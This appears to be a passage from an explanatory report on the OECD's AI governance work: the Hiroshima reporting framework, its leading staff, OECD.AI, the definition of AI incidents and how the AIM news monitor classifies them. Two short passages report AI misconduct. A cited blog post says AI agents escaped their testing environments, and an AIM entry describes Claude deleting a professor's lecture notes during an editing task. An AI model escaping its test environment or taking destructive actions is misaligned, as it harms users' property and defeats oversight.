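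In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues examined the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on its models. These differences make it hard to compare developers.

Most answers were also too general to check. Companies often failed to distinguish what they were doing from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave error rates or test results. For example, a developer might report that it pays outsiders to try to make its model misbehave before release, without saying how many serious failures they found or whether those failures ever delayed a release. Bogen and colleagues put part of the blame on the questions, many of which were only about whether an organisation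 did something.

The reports do have some uses. A business customer can see which risks a supplier chose to discuss, and staff who write a report may notice that nobody in the company is responsible for a particular problem. Journalists, former employees and regulators can also compare the published reports with later events. The slides that Sheehan and Perset presented in 2024 list the US ban on deceptive business practices among the laws relevant to AI. Although reporting is voluntary, a seriously false report could in principle expose a company to liability under that law.

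None of this can show that a system is safe. A company could answer every question honestly and still have safeguards that fail, and a careful company that writes a short report could look worse than a careless one with a good policy team. Bogen and colleagues nonetheless consider the framework a significant advance and want to improve it. Several of them have worked on international AI cooperation, and two, Kerry and Joshua Meltzer, wrote the case for networked governance with Wyckoff, so their criticism of the reports is more persuasive than their general approval.

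On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version. According to the OECD (2026), it has a simpler format, separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use AI, and new material on AI agents. The separate questions should make the reports easier to compare. OECD staff still do not verify the answers. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, and about 20 of them had published a report by late November. Mistral AI, the French model developer, had made the pledge but had not yet published a report.

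Companies and advocacy groups disagree about whether a voluntary system is enough. In a July 2026 post on the OECD's blog, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce welcomed a common framework because differing national rules create problems for companies. CAIDP had urged the G7 in June 2025 to turn the commitments into enforceable law, which the OECD cannot do. The OECD could ask harder questions and check more of the answers, but companies can stop taking part. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring the reports, participating companies objected.

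### What Sheehan and Plonk have said about AI

Sheehan's March 2024 interview is the fullest public account of his views. He supported promoting AI and controlling its risks at the same time, and compared this to putting up guardrails while "building the road itself". He warned of misinformation, wider inequality and "fundamental safety risks", and was concerned about AI systems with significant control over infrastructure or important decisions.

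He openly acknowledged that the OECD lacks formal enforcement powers, and saw peer review and binding laws that borrow from OECD texts as partial substitutes. The OECD has since added an index of each country's progress in carrying out the AI Principles, which should make peer review more specific.

Sheehan doubted that the whole world would soon agree on AI, because countries have different values. Much like Wyckoff, he preferred to begin with like-minded governments and work with others on particular issues. He also thought interoperable rules were more realistic than identical ones. This approach does not settle what to do if one country's rules are too weak to control a risk that crosses borders.

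Sheehan said OECD surveys and case studies had so far found companies reorganising work around AI more than cutting jobs, though he acknowledged concern about longer-term job losses. Those findings, like the figures Wyckoff had cited, are too old to be good evidence about jobs in 2026.

The slides from April 2024 list similar risks: privacy, safety and security, discrimination, manipulated content, disruption to work and education, and problems with intellectual property and competition. They do not mention loss of control over advanced AI, although it had been a prominent subject at the UK's AI Safety Summit five months earlier.

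Sheehan's public record on AI is thin after that, and few public statements on AI from the whole period are clearly Plonk's own. The OECD's blog credits her, Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Perset with *Turning AI ambition into action*, a post of 18 February 2026 about the AI summit in India. One version acknowledges that questions about frontier models and long-term risks "remain critical", then turns to whether AI will improve health care, education and jobs. Another version omits that acknowledgement. Both express hope that the summit would "rebalance the global AI conversation" towards everyday effects. Neither version carries a byline, so it is uncertain how much of the wording is Plonk's.

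At the summit, Plonk was due to moderate a session on AI and food systems, according to the OECD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Secretary-General Mathias Cormann was to give the keynote. On 31 March, Plonk was on the programme of an OECD conference on AI and work, alongside the British ambassador to the OECD and Deputy Secretary-General Yasushi Masaki, but the programme does not record what she said. Masaki, rather than Sheehan or Plonk, gave the public comment when the OECD announced the new Hiroshima framework in May. Sheehan and Plonk run the AI work but seem to leave many of its most visible occasions to their superiors.

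## The AI division and its heads, 2020 to 2026

Karine Perset, who is Franco-American, ran the OECD's daily work on AI for most of the time since 2020. She had been counsellor to STI's directors and then adviser to the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. According to her OECD conference biography, she later headed an AI unit inside the Division for Digital Economy Policy. The unit ran OECD.AI, an online observatory of AI policy, and the expert network ONE AI.

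The AI staff got a division of their own in 2024, probably between 14 March and 13 December. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), approved by the Digital Policy Committee on 14 March 2024, lists Perset and Aranda under the Digital Economy Policy Division. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), approved by GPAI on 13 December 2024, lists Perset, Aranda and Rispal under the new AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division. GPAI, which the new division oversees, merged with the OECD's AI work in the same period, so the two reorganisations may be connected.

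The "emerging digital technologies" in the division's name include quantum and immersive technologies. According to the OECD's page about her, Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud ran GPAI's secretariat from August 2020 and later headed a unit for emerging technologies.

Perset was acting head of the division by GPAI's Belgrade summit in December 2024, and still held that title in September 2025. Russo, Oder and colleagues, who reviewed the EU's AI policy in this period, credit her with strategic direction and editing. She also helped write both papers on AI incidents, under Plonk's supervision.

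Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who is Danish, took the permanent post of head in January 2026. She came from outside the OECD, and Perset, who knew the organisation's AI texts from working there, became her deputy. According to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*, Rendtorff-Smith had been chief policy adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations in New York. Before that she led applied research on AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and she had worked in conflict zones including Afghanistan, Mali and South Sudan.

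### What OECD.AI collects

OECD.AI has a database of AI policies from dozens of jurisdictions. It also publishes news data from a commercial monitoring service, companies' answers to the Hiroshima reporting framework, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and blog posts by staff and outside experts.

A policy entry is short. The one for the OECD's own *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* gives a summary, the type of body responsible, the start year (2025), whether the initiative is active, whether it is binding (it isn't), and a link to the official text. A labour ministry drafting rules for software that screens job applicants could use these entries to look up what other countries have done, discard lapsed policies, separate laws from voluntary guidance, and read the originals. It would have to look elsewhere to find out whether any of the policies worked.

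In June 2026 the OECD also launched an AI Policy Toolkit, which helps officials identify priorities and search for examples that suit their country. It developed the toolkit partly through interviews and workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. These regions have few OECD members, and their ministries are less likely to have many AI specialists.

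The site had 1.7 million visitors in 2024, according to the OECD's *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*. That is a large audience for a policy database, but visitor numbers don't show how many governments changed a policy because of the site.

The blog does not set out OECD policy, though readers can easily mistake it for policy. On 4 December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé published a guest post there, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* They wrote that AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their testing environments, and recommended making society more resilient instead of relying only on predictions of what will go wrong. The post carries a disclaimer that the opinions are theirs alone, and posts by OECD staff carry the same disclaimer. The two papers on AI incidents have more standing because government delegates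 approved them before publication.

### What counts as an AI incident

Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

- harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections;
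- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An incident is "serious" if, for example, someone dies, and a serious incident becomes a "disaster" if it disrupts a community so badly that the community may be unable to cope using only its own resources.

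The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* illustrates the idea with a romance scam. Scammers used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince a woman that she was in touch with the actor Brad Pitt. She sent them 830,000 euros.

This is clearly an incident. The AI systems probably worked as designed, but "use" includes deliberate misuse. The scammers, not the software, took the money, but the definition covers indirect causes, and the fake videos made the lie believable. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and the woman's distress could count as harm to health. Each country decides whether the incident was "serious".

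If she had recognised the first video as a fake and paid nothing, it would have been a near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a hazard. But if the discovery had left her badly distressed, it could still have been an incident, since psychological harm is enough.

In November 2026 the OECD's AIM, an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news, listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes during a routine editing task. The notes belonged to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and turned out to be recoverable. AIM labelled the case an incident because the deletion itself had harmed his property, though a reasonable person could call it a near miss.

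### How AIM turns news into incidents

The OECD's expert group on AI incidents started AIM, which has had support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The first version came out in 2023. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process has worked as follows since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events with tags such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
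2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and removes the ones that seem irrelevant. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then classify each article separately, using its text. The most common label wins, so if one article describes an incident and two describe a hazard, AIM records a hazard. If none of them describes either, the event drops out.
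4. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles in different outlets, giving preference to the highest-ranked outlets in each country. It also records details such as the type of harm, its severity and who suffered it.
5. AIM finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them belong together. If none do, AIM creates a new entry.

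The system runs daily and keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A long court case could therefore enter the database several times.

No step in this procedure requires a person to check the label. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that the older system AIM used before November 2024 was about 90% accurate in tests at spotting incidents, but only 57% accurate at identifying the type of harm. The OECD's description of the current system does not include comparable scores. That description may also be out of date, because AIM's explanations in November 2026 refer to categories, such as "beneficial use", that are missing from it.

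Some mistakes are easy to see, such as one in an entry dated 27 November 2026 about a surge in AI-driven data breaches in South Korea. Its AI-generated summary places the surge in 2023, which is almost certainly the wrong year.

By the time those late-November entries appeared, the OECD's *AIM* contained about 19,438 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,935 when its newest entries dated from 10 November. It was therefore adding roughly 30 a day. The AI Incident Database, a separate project in which people review each case, grows far more slowly. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 new incidents there from February to April 2026, a little over one a day.

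AIM gives the Secretariat unusual freedom, because governments approved the definitions but do not vote on the 30 or so labels the software applies each day.

### Does AIM measure harm or news coverage?

The main objection to AIM is that a count of news stories depends on what journalists choose to cover. Newspapers will cover a deepfake of a prime minister, but a person who loses a benefit payment because of a faulty algorithm may never find out that an algorithm was involved, and probably won't interest a reporter. The count can also rise without any increase in harm, for instance when AIM covers more languages. In 2024 the OECD announced a collaboration with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority to add incidents reported in Arabic.

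The total is even harder to interpret because it mixes incidents and hazards. AIM had eight entries dated 27 November when its total stood at 19,438, and six of them were hazards. Four of the six were warnings or forecasts from an AI safety researcher, JP Morgan, a Bank of Japan official and Germany's financial regulator. A day earlier, AIM had listed a speech by the Pope about military AI. This may not be a software error, since Perset and Aranda's definition of a hazard includes risks that could lead to incidents. But the total isn't a measure of harm, because it counts a speech and an 830,000-euro theft as one entry each.

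The OECD accepts much of this. It labels AIM a "media discourse monitor", and its *AI Incidents* describes news reports as a starting point, because many incidents never become public. The OECD sees AIM as a "reality check" on whether the definitions work in practice. It plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that people submit directly.

Its other answer is to publish incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, even though the incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The percentage corrects for the growth in AI news, but it still measures only news. If companies announce twice as many products, the share can fall while just as many people get hurt. For the same reason, AIM cannot support the OECD's statement, also in *AI Incidents*, that existing data show an "exponential increase" in incidents, unless the statement refers to reported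 incidents.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) makes better use of the data. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and compares each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes gain attention, some lose it, and others get it intermittently. Governments can use this to see what the public is reading about, or which risks have dropped out of the news.

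### A common form for reporting incidents

Direct reports would give AIM a source besides journalists, but countries would need to ask for similar information. The OECD set up its expert group on AI incidents in January 2023 to work on this and on AIM. Its four co-chairs were Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of the US standards institute NIST, Mark Latonero, who moved from the White House to the US AI Safety Institute, and Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Contributors came from governments, companies such as IBM and Microsoft, and the organisation behind the AI Incident Database.

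Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible questions from four sources: the OECD's 2022 classification framework, its portal on product recalls, AIM, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

A person reporting an incident must provide only seven items: a title, a description, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm, the AI system's connection to the incident, and some information about themselves. The victim of the Brad Pitt scam could describe what happened, attach the messages, select "economic/property" and "psychological" harm, and choose intentional misuse as the connection. She would not need to know which program had made the videos.

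This makes the form easy for victims to use, but the name of the AI system, the company behind it, the date and the country are all optional, so a valid report may not help a regulator find the product. Countries can make more questions compulsory, and a regulator that wants reports from developers would have good reason to do so.

The framework is voluntary and doesn't prescribe how to respond to an incident. The working party discussed a draft in June 2024, and GPAI approved the final version that December. The OECD's methodology for AIM still describes the open submission process as under development.

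### Indicators, an index and interviews

The OECD has also tried to measure what AI can do and how well governments are prepared for it. In 2025 it published the AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities in nine areas, from language and problem solving to vision and robotics. Each area has a five-level scale, with the top level the hardest for AI to reach. According to the OECD, the work took five years, with 32 experts writing the technical chapters and another 25 reviewing them. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* attributes the indicators to the OECD's AI and Future of Skills project, so they were not the AI division's work.

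The experts found AI strongest in areas such as language and vision, and weaker in social intelligence, creativity and physical tasks. The OECD (2025) finalised these ratings in November 2024, so they are two years old and no longer a reliable guide to what AI can do. The scales may stay useful for longer, provided that someone updates the ratings much more often.

In a follow-up, the OECD (2026) compared the nine abilities with the requirements of different occupations. It found that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision. It cautioned that the actual effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change. Such comparisons become outdated when the capability ratings they use do.

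The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026), published on 19 February 2026, scores countries on 28 indicators grouped under the AI Principles' five recommendations to governments. It uses both existing OECD.AI data and new measures. A government can see where it is behind its neighbours, but its combined score depends on how much weight each indicator gets. The five values-based principles, which include safety and accountability, have no headings of their own, so a country could score well mainly because of its investment, infrastructure and skills.

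The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations*, published on 15 September 2026, is based on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they develop, use and supervise AI agents, and what benefits and problems they have encountered. Interviews are a sensible way to study something this new because they can reveal practices that a questionnaire would miss. However, they cannot show how common those practices are, and organisations with poor controls have little reason to volunteer.

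Politicians use the OECD's analysis. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) presents a draft resolution to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that cites OECD evidence on productivity, automation and job quality. The draft also welcomes the OECD's work on identifying AI incidents and assessing AI capabilities, but does not examine how accurate that work is.

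### What Perset and Rendtorff-Smith have said about AI

Perset argued for international cooperation on the grounds that many countries use the same technology. In *Karine Perset* (2025), an interview with Kevin Werbach for The Road to Accountable AI, she explained that common algorithms create shared risks as AI spreads through the economy. Without compatible safeguards, countries may repeat one another's mistakes. She also thought that governments could strengthen innovation and public trust by coordinating and sharing data responsibly. This is a good argument for exchanging information about incidents but a weaker one for common rules, because two governments can agree on what went wrong and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

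In August 2026 TIME magazine named Perset one of the 100 most influential people in AI. TIME's *Karine Perset* (2026) quotes her as saying that most of her job is "getting 46 governments to understand the same thing the same way". She conceded that the OECD's definitions "aren't perfect" but said they were the only ones that exist. Other definitions do exist, but only the OECD's have been agreed on by so many governments. Perset and Aranda had reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and their definition of an incident drew on a draft of the EU's AI Act.

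Perset also told TIME that the accountability principle matters more as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. Accountability is harder when an AI agent acts for hours without supervision, because the developer, the company using it and the person who gave the instructions can all blame one another. Under the AI Principles, each of them should be accountable according to their role, but the Principles do not specify how to divide the blame.

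Rendtorff-Smith has a much shorter public record on AI, which includes an OECD blog post on the India summit credited to her, Plonk and Perset. Her career suggests an interest in AI's role in war and peacekeeping, which the AI Principles barely cover, but she has not yet set out a distinct position on AI risk.
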